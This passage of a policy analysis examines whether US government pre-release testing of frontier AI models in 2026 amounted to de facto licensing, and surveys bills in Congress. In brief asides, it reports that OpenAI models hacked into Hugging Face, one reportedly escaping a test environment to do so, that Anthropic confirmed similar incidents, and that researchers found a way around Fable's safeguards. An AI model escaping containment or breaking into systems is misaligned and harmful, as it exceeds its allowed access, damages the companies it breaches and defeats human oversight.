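During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment with restricted employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This improves the test because the safeguards are nearly complete, but it also makes any delay more expensive because the company has a nearly finished product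 that it isn't yet selling.

*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the arrangement depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". According to Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought that was too weak a basis, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" and worried that the system would do too little. The month before, OpenAI's models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models.

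Other critics thought the same secrecy would let officials do too much. Thierer told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not learn which companies were taking part, what criteria the testers used or who got early access.

McGuire and Thierer could both be right, because officials might ignore one company's refusal and punish another's. But secrecy doesn't make the testing a licence. None of the reported provisions would let the government refuse a release, and a 30-day limit improves on the open-ended negotiations of June. Secrecy may even reduce participation. Semafor found people in the industry who worried that companies left out of the briefings wouldn't volunteer, because they didn't know enough about what they would be volunteering for. Few companies would risk staying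 out if they believed the testing was a licence.

### GPT-6 Astra and the autumn

GPT-6 Astra was the first major release after the administration completed the framework. In early September, Altman confirmed that the model had gone through the voluntary government review, which he called a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Lutnick was interviewing him at an international meeting of ministers, so Altman was unlikely to criticize the review there.

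OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations. By OpenAI's own measure, it was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 and the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this level as the ability, with suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give Astra to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days" and to keep the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

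OpenAI had earlier slowed the release to add safety testing, after determining that Astra might reach the Critical level. The company seems to have made that decision itself, under its own safety policy. In June, by contrast, Altman had publicly blamed the government for the limited launch, which he called "bad news".

Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 and reached the public faster, but that does not necessarily mean official pressure had eased, because the two launches aren't fully comparable. The request about GPT-5.6 came at the last minute and forced OpenAI to change its plans. By September there was a procedure, and a company that expects a 30-day review can schedule its launch around it. Any waiting would then happen before the company announces a date, where outsiders cannot see it. The launch could have looked the same even if officials had asked for changes to Astra or made it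 clear that they wanted OpenAI to wait.

Later that month, OpenAI pulled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1, after widespread security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). We can't conclude much about licensing from this alone, because companies sometimes hold back models for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with the original Mythos in April, before the order existed.

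On September 29, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies and secured a voluntary accord that he called "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The plan also included board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Duball took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

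That reading seems fair for now. The administration had shown in June how much pressure it could apply, but it accepted only promises from six companies about how they would run themselves. The promises of July 2023 also looked like self-regulation until Biden imposed his reporting rule three months later, so the accord does not rule out something stricter.

### The five questions applied

The table applies the same five questions to each case. The last row differs because the accord covers how companies govern themselves, not the review of a particular model.

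| Case | Must the developer submit the model? | Can the government stop the release? | What happens after a refusal? | Is the standard public? | Is there a deadline or an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | No, though Anthropic had given access | Yes, for foreign users, through export controls | Ignoring the controls would have risked legal penalties | No | No deadline; Anthropic negotiated in private and a customer sued |
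| GPT-5.6 (June and July) | No | Not through the request, but export controls were in use against a rival | Unknown, because OpenAI agreed | No | Neither; the limited preview lasted 13 days |
| The framework (August) | No | No reported power to do so | Possibly a loss of official goodwill | No, and the benchmark is classified | 30 days; no reported appeal |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | No | Not through the review | Unknown, because OpenAI took part | No | 30 days; no reported appeal |
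| The accord (September) | No legal duty | No new legal power | No legal penalty | General commitments, not a test | Does not apply |

The "no" in every row of the first column is the administration's best evidence that it had not created a licensing system. The column on refusals is more of a problem for the administration. It is easiest to tell that a scheme is optional when someone declines to take part and nothing happens, but two of the entries in that column are unknown.

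### The argument that this was licensing

Dean Ball argued early that US testing worked as a licence. When Trump signed the order, Ball thought it really established an involuntary approval system, although it resembled his own proposal from May. By late June, with Fable offline and GPT-5.6 restricted, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a licence. He was about to join OpenAI, which had a stake in the matter, but he wrote that the views were his own.

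Ball also explained that even a short delay can hurt a developer, because it recovers much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Companies are also building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, which they cannot do if the government limits a model to 100 or so approved customers. He thought this kind of restriction could set off a market panic. The financial harm is a good reason to dislike the policy, but it also helps explain why companies would go along with it, because a developer that is losing money every week has little time to fight over the legal limits of the Commerce Department's powers.

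One of Ball's predictions turned out to be wrong. He expected the government to answer "no" to every request to release such a model to the general public until officials had a safety standard to rely on. Fable came back on July 1 and GPT-5.6 went on general sale on July 9, both before the administration had finished its framework. Evidently a new classifier satisfied officials in one case and some undisclosed changes satisfied them in the other. The system is therefore less restrictive than Ball feared, but no less like licensing, because officials still grant permission after bargaining in private.

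In August, Adam Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The paper was published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so the complaint did not come only from free-market advocates. Conner said the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every future frontier model, and that OpenAI's agreement two weeks later showed the threat was working. Conner objected to a president restricting models in secret, without rules from Congress. The paper did not deny that a president might sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and it allowed that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

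As an example of what secrecy could hide, Conner imagined the government naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. No such case is known, but under an unpublished framework the public would have no reliable way of finding out.

The claim about OpenAI's motives is the weak point in this case. OpenAI surely noticed what had happened to Anthropic, but Conner inferred the effect on OpenAI from the order of events. OpenAI's public statements only partly support this inference. They show that the government's request changed the company's plan and that it agreed in order to reach a general release sooner, but not that it believed a refusal would bring export controls.

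Londoño, who had called the system a licence "in disguise" in July, based his argument more on the lack of an explanation. He wrote that officials had evaluated, restricted and then re-released the models, but no one knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had similarly described a "shadow AI policy" in which the administration shaped the industry company by company without spelling out the rules. These are mainly complaints about arbitrary government, which can exist without a licensing system.

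### The argument that it was not

One argument that testing did not work as a licence is that no statute required permission to release a model. Anthropic released Fable without asking for permission, and the model stayed on the market for three days. The Commerce Department then imposed restrictions using a power over exports that does not depend on the testing agreements or the June order. These facts do not settle whether the tests contributed to the restrictions.

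OpenAI's account also counts against the licensing argument. OpenAI said it had agreed to its restricted launch, whereas Anthropic had no choice, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. A White House request puts pressure on a company, but companies sometimes refuse. On this view, OpenAI made a commercial decision to stay on good terms with the government while it helped write the rules.

The administration also intervened in very few releases. Officials acted against models they thought could find and exploit software flaws as well as Mythos could, and they left Anthropic's other models alone. A licensing system would normally apply to every product in a category, but in June officials had not defined a category and were reacting to two products that had alarmed them.

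These points show that the US had no formal system of pre-release licensing. They are weaker evidence against de facto licensing, which depends on what companies can do in practice. The White House official who said that no permission was "required or granted" was answering a legal question. The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but the order's disclaimer is narrower than that.

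A better defence is that nobody showed that OpenAI was unable to release GPT-5.6 without approval. OpenAI chose not to try, and the White House might have complained but done nothing if it had.

### Which releases fit which reading?

The release of GPT-5.6 came closest to de facto licensing. Officials intervened before the public launch and approved the first customers. They then ran further tests, and OpenAI went ahead once it had what it called a green light. The company could perhaps have refused, but two weeks earlier the government had forced its main rival's best model off the market, and few boards would risk similar treatment to save 13 days. "De facto licensing" describes this case reasonably well, though the evidence comes partly from anonymous sources and a leaked memo.

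The description "de facto licence" fits Fable and Mythos less well. The government did not stop their original launch, and the later restriction was a formal legal order, not a de facto one. For the 18 days that the controls lasted, the law required Anthropic to have a licence for foreign users. Anthropic then needed officials' agreement to restore the models, which is the part that resembles preclearance.

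The launch of GPT-6 Astra fits the view that testing was voluntary somewhat better than the view that it worked as a licence. The government reviewed the model, but the known delay came from OpenAI's own safety policy, and the company did not blame officials for the staged launch. The launch would fit both views equally well if OpenAI had privately understood that it must not release the model until the reviewers were satisfied. It remains unclear whether officials reviewed Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or asked for changes to them, so these releases can't be counted as evidence for either view.

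The case for de facto licensing is therefore strong for one release in the early summer and unproven for those that followed. A company could settle the question by launching a model that clearly falls under the framework without offering it for review. If officials let the launch go ahead and didn't retaliate later, it would be hard to keep calling the system a licence. Companies have a good reason not to try this, since the first to do so would bear all the consequences if officials did block the launch or retaliate.

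## Did the testing programme bring about the restrictions?

The government restricted Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 less than two years after the first testing agreements and within weeks of Executive Order 14409. Critics of the order had predicted something like this. But the timing doesn't prove that testing caused the restrictions. To show that, one would need reason to think that without testing the government would have left the models alone, or acted later or more mildly.

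### Three explanations

Testing may have made control practical. CyberScoop wrote that CAISI had quietly become a key hub for assessing threats from AI systems, partly through informal work with OpenAI and Anthropic. So when Mythos alarmed officials, the government already had contacts at the companies and ways to measure a model's hacking skills, and it expected to see new models early. If this explanation is right, the evidence should show that test results influenced the June decisions and that officials worked through the people who ran the tests.

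Dean Ball thinks the models' capabilities caused the restrictions. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that "the fundamental reality of AI progress" was driving the administration, not anyone's rhetoric. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* similarly argued that sufficiently capable models force a national security response even from governments that dislike regulation. It appeared just after the signing, before officials had restricted either company's models. On this view, officials would have stepped in once a model could hack well enough, whether or not the government had tested it.

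The last explanation, which Ball attributes to Marc Andreessen, is that AI safety advocates frightened politicians into acting. If this is right, officials should have repeated the advocates' arguments and adopted the measures they had asked for.

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, officials might have wanted to intervene because of the models' capabilities and been able to do so because of the testing programme.

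### Whose complaint led to the June 12 decision?

The complaint came from Amazon. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround his researchers had found in Fable to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

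The NSA then reviewed Amazon's findings. A White House official said that afterwards they felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report. Officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model, and Bessent told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a "bad decision" by not agreeing. At President Trump's direction, Lutnick called Amodei to tell him that export controls were coming, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

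So the complaint reached the government outside the testing programme. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) pointed out that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned launch without hearing an objection. Anthropic itself said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable. If that is right, the government's early look at the model led it to accept the launch, and it changed its mind three days later because of a private company's report.

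Relations between Anthropic and the administration had soured before Amazon called. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to let use Mythos. The company later disclosed about 50 more, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan relayed. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off the firm's access when asked, but the administration had by then threatened export controls, according to the White House. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* therefore called Amazon's findings the last straw. It also noted that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the *Post*, which was relevant because the story made Amazon's part look smaller.

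This earlier dispute partly supports the idea that voluntary cooperation led to control. Anthropic had consulted officials about its customers, and the officials came to expect a say and felt misled when the customer list grew. But the consultation was about who could use Mythos and had little to do with CAISI's tests.

Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order. This is better evidence for the critics, because officials were speaking as though Anthropic had broken a rule, even though the order was voluntary and the agencies had not yet set up its framework. But they complained after imposing the controls, so the complaint may have been a justification for the controls rather than a motive.

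### What CAISI did during the crisis

Ball thought the administration was short of technical expertise. He wrote that it had fired CAISI's new director within days, and that the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos.

News reports largely confirm the firing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days in April before the White House removed him. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a milder account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026), saying it had picked someone else while Burns was still joining. It chose Chris Fall, who had run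 the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. CAISI therefore did have a director in June, though Fall resigned in July.

The stop-work order is much less certain. Ball wrote that CAISI's staff could not even communicate with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a narrower account from the *Wall Street Journal*, in which officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models but expected it to keep evaluating them and working with other agencies. Two sources told Transformer that the testing continued. CAISI also published an evaluation of a Chinese model on May 1, announced three agreements with companies on May 5, and seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown. A brief pause is consistent with those dates, but a stop lasting most of the period is hard to reconcile with them.

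Transformer found that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" in the decisions about both companies, and that its evaluations of Anthropic's model seem to have had little influence. The administration had also been sidelining CAISI in other ways. In a June 26 letter, Republican senator Ted Budd asked White House officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The June order does not mention CAISI. CAISI was also missing from the agencies listed for "Gold Eagle", a White House clearinghouse that coordinates security reviews and manages access to some advanced models, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

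An administration that wanted to build a licensing system on CAISI's voluntary tests would be unlikely to have treated CAISI this way. The critics could answer that the work had moved to agencies with more power, and the *Journal* reported that some officials believed the order gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing.

CAISI mattered more once the controls were in place. A US official told Axios that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and the company had to make more. Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. The testers were now helping to decide whether a product could return to the market. Their involvement could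 have prolonged the ban, because they rejected the first fixes. It could also have shortened the ban, because officials might have had no basis for lifting the controls without testers they trusted.

The testing explanation fits GPT-5.6 better. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials before its launch, and they could not have asked the company to limit a release they knew nothing about. Without early access, officials might still have acted after the launch, as they did with Fable. Early access seems to have let them intervene sooner and more quietly, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to.

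### Capabilities, personalities and alarm

Ball's explanation accounts for that motive better than the others do. An administration official told Axios in June that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 fell into the second group because of its "Mythos-like" abilities.

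Capabilities alone don't explain the restrictions, though. Anthropic found that older models could do what Amazon had got Fable to do, and cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. If officials had been responding only to capabilities, they should have been more worried about GPT-6 Astra than about GPT-5.6, yet they interfered less visibly with Astra's launch.

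Personal hostility probably made the action against Anthropic harsher. Trump told Axios (2026) that a week earlier he had "maybe" seen the company or its chief executive as a national security threat. Officials complained that Anthropic dismissed their concerns, though one at the White House said the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon was unrelated. Hostility cannot fully explain the restrictions either, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and still had to limit its launch.

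Andreessen has long argued that alarm about AI is behind the demand for regulation. In 2023 he said he had written an essay defending AI because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). Soon afterwards he compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, arguing that "Baptists" sincerely believe in the danger while "bootleggers" use the rules for their own benefit (Fortune, 2023).

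His comments from June 2026 are less direct. In a post summarised by Coinlive, he ironically described the supposed benefits of AI regulation, including a large compliance industry, but drew no single conclusion. In that summary, he doesn't blame safety advocates for the export controls, so Ball may have been referring to another statement.

The best case for the advocacy explanation rests on Anthropic's warnings. The company had repeatedly said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. It then released Fable and had to persuade officials that a way round Fable's safeguards was minor, and its earlier warnings probably made that harder. But UK AISI's tests of Mythos had shown that the warnings described a real ability. The warnings were also one of the ways officials learned about that ability, so it is hard to separate their effect from the effect of the model.

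The officials who made the decision were not natural allies of the safety movement. Ball recalled a leaked draft order from about seven months before the crisis that called AI's catastrophic risks a "purely speculative suspicion". The officials also did not adopt the compulsory approval that Steve Bannon and his allies had demanded. Techdirt pointed out that Andreessen had backed the administration that was restricting these models.

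### Does refusing a modest process invite a harsher one?

Ball partly blames people who played down the risks. He wrote that many of the officials now making decisions were new to AI policy and had been inclined to ignore the problem because of bad advice. He added that people in the field had talked for years about raising the government's awareness early so that it would not overreact later.

Frazier and Rozenshtein made a related argument on May 26, after Trump had cancelled the first signing. They wrote that the cancellation left officials to seek access case by case and left the government without an orderly way to respond to a serious incident. They expected such an incident sooner or later, and argued that a White House under intense political pressure would then have to improvise, which they called "a recipe for overreach". By their argument, opponents were choosing between rules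 they could contest now and panicked regulation later.

Seventeen days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls. Officials had given Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, and Axios called the controls a blunt instrument used in haste. This is close to what Frazier and Rozenshtein had feared, although one company's report triggered the controls rather than an attack.

It doesn't show that cancelling the first signing caused the overreaction. If Trump had signed on May 21 with the same 60-day deadline, the framework would have been due on July 20, more than five weeks after the controls. The argument is stronger as a criticism of the longer delay. If the administration had begun writing rules in 2025, it might have had a procedure ready when Amazon called.

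Critics answer that a settled process also gives officials a ready tool. Even Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a voluntary review could become a requirement. Once a benchmark and a customary waiting period exist, an official can ask for a delay at short notice, and a company that refuses appears to break the rules. The complaint that Anthropic had not "honored" the order suggests how quickly this can happen.

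Having a process would not have removed the Commerce Department's blunt export powers either, because the order left them intact. Frazier and Rozenshtein are right that the absence of rules did not protect Anthropic. But their argument supports a process only if officials use it instead of their emergency powers. Astra launched after the framework was ready and had a smoother launch, as Frazier and Rozenshtein would expect. A critic could reply that officials don't need to make public threats once companies have learned to wait.

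### What documents would settle it?

The most useful document would be CAISI's pre-launch assessment of Fable, with a record of who received it and when. If the assessment contained a warning about the weakness and officials cited it on June 12, the testing programme contributed directly to the controls. The programme did not contribute in this way if the assessment raised no serious concern or no senior official had read it.

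The NSA's advice from May and early June would show whether the agency wanted export controls because of Mythos's capabilities, the suspected Chinese connection, or something it learned through voluntary access. Anthropic's correspondence with the government could show whether anyone had approved Fable's release. For GPT-5.6, the most important record is the one that shows why the White House asked for a limited launch. The critics' case would be stronger if the reason was a test result, and Ball's would be stronger if it was a general policy covering any model as capable as Mythos.

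In August Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick asking why the administration had removed CAISI's directors and blocked its reports, but he did not ask what CAISI had found when it tested Fable (Khanna, 2026).

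## Which US proposals tied testing to permission to release?

None of the bills in Congress on dangerous AI models had become law by early December 2026, and most would not have created a licence. The bills are easiest to tell apart by what happens if officials do nothing. A developer that needs a licence has to keep waiting, whereas one subject to an emergency power can release its model unless officials intervene. Compulsory testing falls between the two.

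### From a licence to a compulsory test

The clearest licensing proposal from members of Congress, and one of the oldest, is a short framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published in September 2023. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body and hold a licence if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would need programmes for testing before deployment, managing risk, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The framework consisted of principles rather than bill text, so it left open whether a company would need the licence before training a model or only before releasing it.

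Two years later the same senators introduced a milder measure, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the main threshold in Biden's reporting rule. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and developers would have to take part and supply whatever the department requested for it, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered system, even as a free download, without meeting these duties. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

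The tests have no pass mark. The department would try to break the model's safeguards, estimate the likelihood of various dangerous incidents and give the developer a formal report. A developer that had cooperated fully could then release its model even if the model had done terribly on the tests. But the bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not define what counts as taking part. If the department decided that taking part meant waiting until the tests were over, or kept asking for more material, the developer would have to delay the release or risk the fine.

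Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, accepted that the bill would not let the department regulate developers. But it called the duty to hand over information, backed by a fine, "a de facto regulatory scheme" and said this was certain to turn into active regulation. It also noted that the bill provides no new money.

This prediction is better supported than most similar ones about CAISI, because the bill would require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan within 360 days recommending, among other things, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of this, and it would also have to approve any change to the definition of a covered system. The programme would end after seven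 years unless Congress renewed it.

So Blumenthal and Hawley went from proposing a licence to proposing a compulsory test, whereas critics of voluntary testing expect testing to lead to licensing. They may have decided that a test would be easier to get through Congress and would produce evidence to justify a licence later. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, seems to have borrowed the idea, since two sections of the broad draft AI legislation her office published in 2026 have the same headings as the main parts of their bill.

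### Warner's waiting periods

On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, unveiled the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The bill would require developers to give the NSA any frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before releasing it.

Warner's bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities rather than the computing power used to build it. A model counts if it performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition is wider than the one in Executive Order 14409, which covers only cyber capabilities. A new board within NIST, with members from government, industry and elsewhere, would develop the tests for deciding which capabilities qualify.

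After testing, the NSA would send the developer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a note by the law firm King & Spalding, calls the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". That seems right for a company that complies, but the bill is much closer to a ban for one that refuses. The attorney general would first give the company seven days to withdraw the model from the market and give the NSA access. Otherwise, the company would pay at least $100,000 for each day that the model stayed on sale without the agency's guidance.

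King & Spalding found that the bill does not cover what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days, provides no way to settle a dispute over the results, and leaves unclear how a company would take part in a classified review of its own model. The lack of a rule for late tests favours the developer, which could launch on schedule under the current text with testing unfinished. The missing dispute process matters less than it would under a licence, since a bad result would not block release.

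Warner came closer to a vote with another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It involves an AI Safety Board and access to models 45 days before release, which is half the period in the May draft of Trump's order but more than twice the period in Warner's July bill. On September 29 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The attempt therefore did not show how a majority would have voted.

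### A Senate draft with a power to block

Cruz was himself negotiating a bill that might have gone further. On September 11 Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were considering letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Under the terms summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block their models. The rules would apply to the most capable models and override state AI laws.

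Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In 2024, Cruz had accused AI companies of exaggerating danger to capture their regulators. He said the new talks were about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, so he may have meant a much narrower power than the reports suggest.

This would have been a licence if every developer had to submit its model and wait for the government's approval. If releases could go ahead unless the government found a reason to step in, it would have had a veto only for exceptional cases. The negotiators had not made public which arrangement would apply. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test and verify their models, which suggests that at least the testing would have been compulsory. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the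 tests and how much power the government should have.

The Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying he was frustrated and that a committee vote could come only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and emergency orders

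The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's page for the bill lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two committees.

It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on richer developers. Every developer of such a model would publish a report on its risks before or at the time of release, and would tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and have more than $50 million in revenue, would also have to register, publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for an annual audit of whether they had followed it. Developers in the top tier, which starts at $10 billion in spending and $5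 billion in revenue, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

The bill licenses only these auditors. It doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release, or any government body to test it. The auditor reports at least every six months, on its own timetable rather than the developer's launch schedule. The developer must then explain in writing what it will do about any recommendations.

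Registration comes closest to a permit, because a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's address, owners and contacts, and the bill does not let officials reject one because they dislike a model. Loesel's account of how registration turned into approval in China is a reason to watch this provision. But US officials would need new legal authority to do the same, and the fine for not registering is only $10,000 a day.

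The bill's real power over releases is in its emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
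2. Within 10 days of receiving the order, the developer can ask for a hearing. The secretary has 30 days to decide, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. While the provisional order is in force, the secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. This requires a full written finding.
4. The secretary can renew the final order for 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time and no limit on the number of renewals.

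Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but could challenge a provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

The threshold is lower than the word "imminent" suggests. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a cyber weapon. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". A secretary could argue that a model with strong hacking skills meets that definition from the day it exists, even if nobody expects an attack soon.

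The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a provisional order under the procedure could have covered the whole episode without any court reviewing whether the evidence was good enough. But the order would have had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy within three days.

The bill would also limit officials' power. Under its exclusivity clause, an emergency order would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. This protects developers more than the disclaimer in Trump's order, which a company cannot enforce. But the clause covers only action taken substantially on that ground. Lutnick had cited foreign military intelligence, which the department might argue is a different ground.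 The clause would also do little about a polite request like the one OpenAI received, because such a request is already unenforceable and a court declaration saying so would not change that.

Critics of the bill disagree about whether it is too weak or simply unfinished. The bill's text supports the claim in the title of a LessWrong forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The under secretary who would write the rules and license the auditors first appears in the list of definitions, and fees from developers would pay only for running the register.

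In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objected that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. The auditor would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but the secretary would not have to act. Sexton also worried that auditors paid by the developers might approve models without proper scrutiny, and that giving a politician the final decision exposes it to politics.

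### Earlier drafts and a kill switch

Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. It too relied on private verifiers and, like the FRONTIER Act, did not require a decision on each release. According to Sexton, the draft would have given CAISI at least $100 million a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but said industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it.

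The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is about stopping a system that is already running. It would require AI companies to include a shutdown mechanism that a human can activate, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Lieu and Moran introduced it days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. A shutdown mechanism could help in an incident like that, but it would be much less useful for a model with public weights, because the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

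### The proposals compared

Of these proposals, only the 2023 framework and the vetting scheme in the Third Way memo amount to approval before release. Under the Third Way scheme, a model that failed its review could not be sold. The 2025 bill and Warner's July bill would make testing compulsory without giving testers a veto. The FRONTIER Act combines audits with a power to stop particular models, and the Senate draft may have given officials a broader version of that power. In the table, a dash marks a point that is unsettled or does not apply.

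| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | Must release wait? | Who can stop it? | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley framework (2023) | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | The developer, as a condition of its licence | Yes, for a licence | An independent oversight body | — | Framework only |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Until the developer has met its duties to take part | Nobody because of a bad result | At least $1 million a day | Not passed |
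| Secure AI Development Act (July 2026) | Models with dangerous capabilities | NSA | 21 days | Nobody because of a bad result | At least $100,000 a day | Not passed |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (2026) | — | — | Access 45 days before release | — | — | Cruz blocked it on September 29 |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | The most capable models | In dispute | — | The government, subject to a court challenge | — | Talks stalled before the election |
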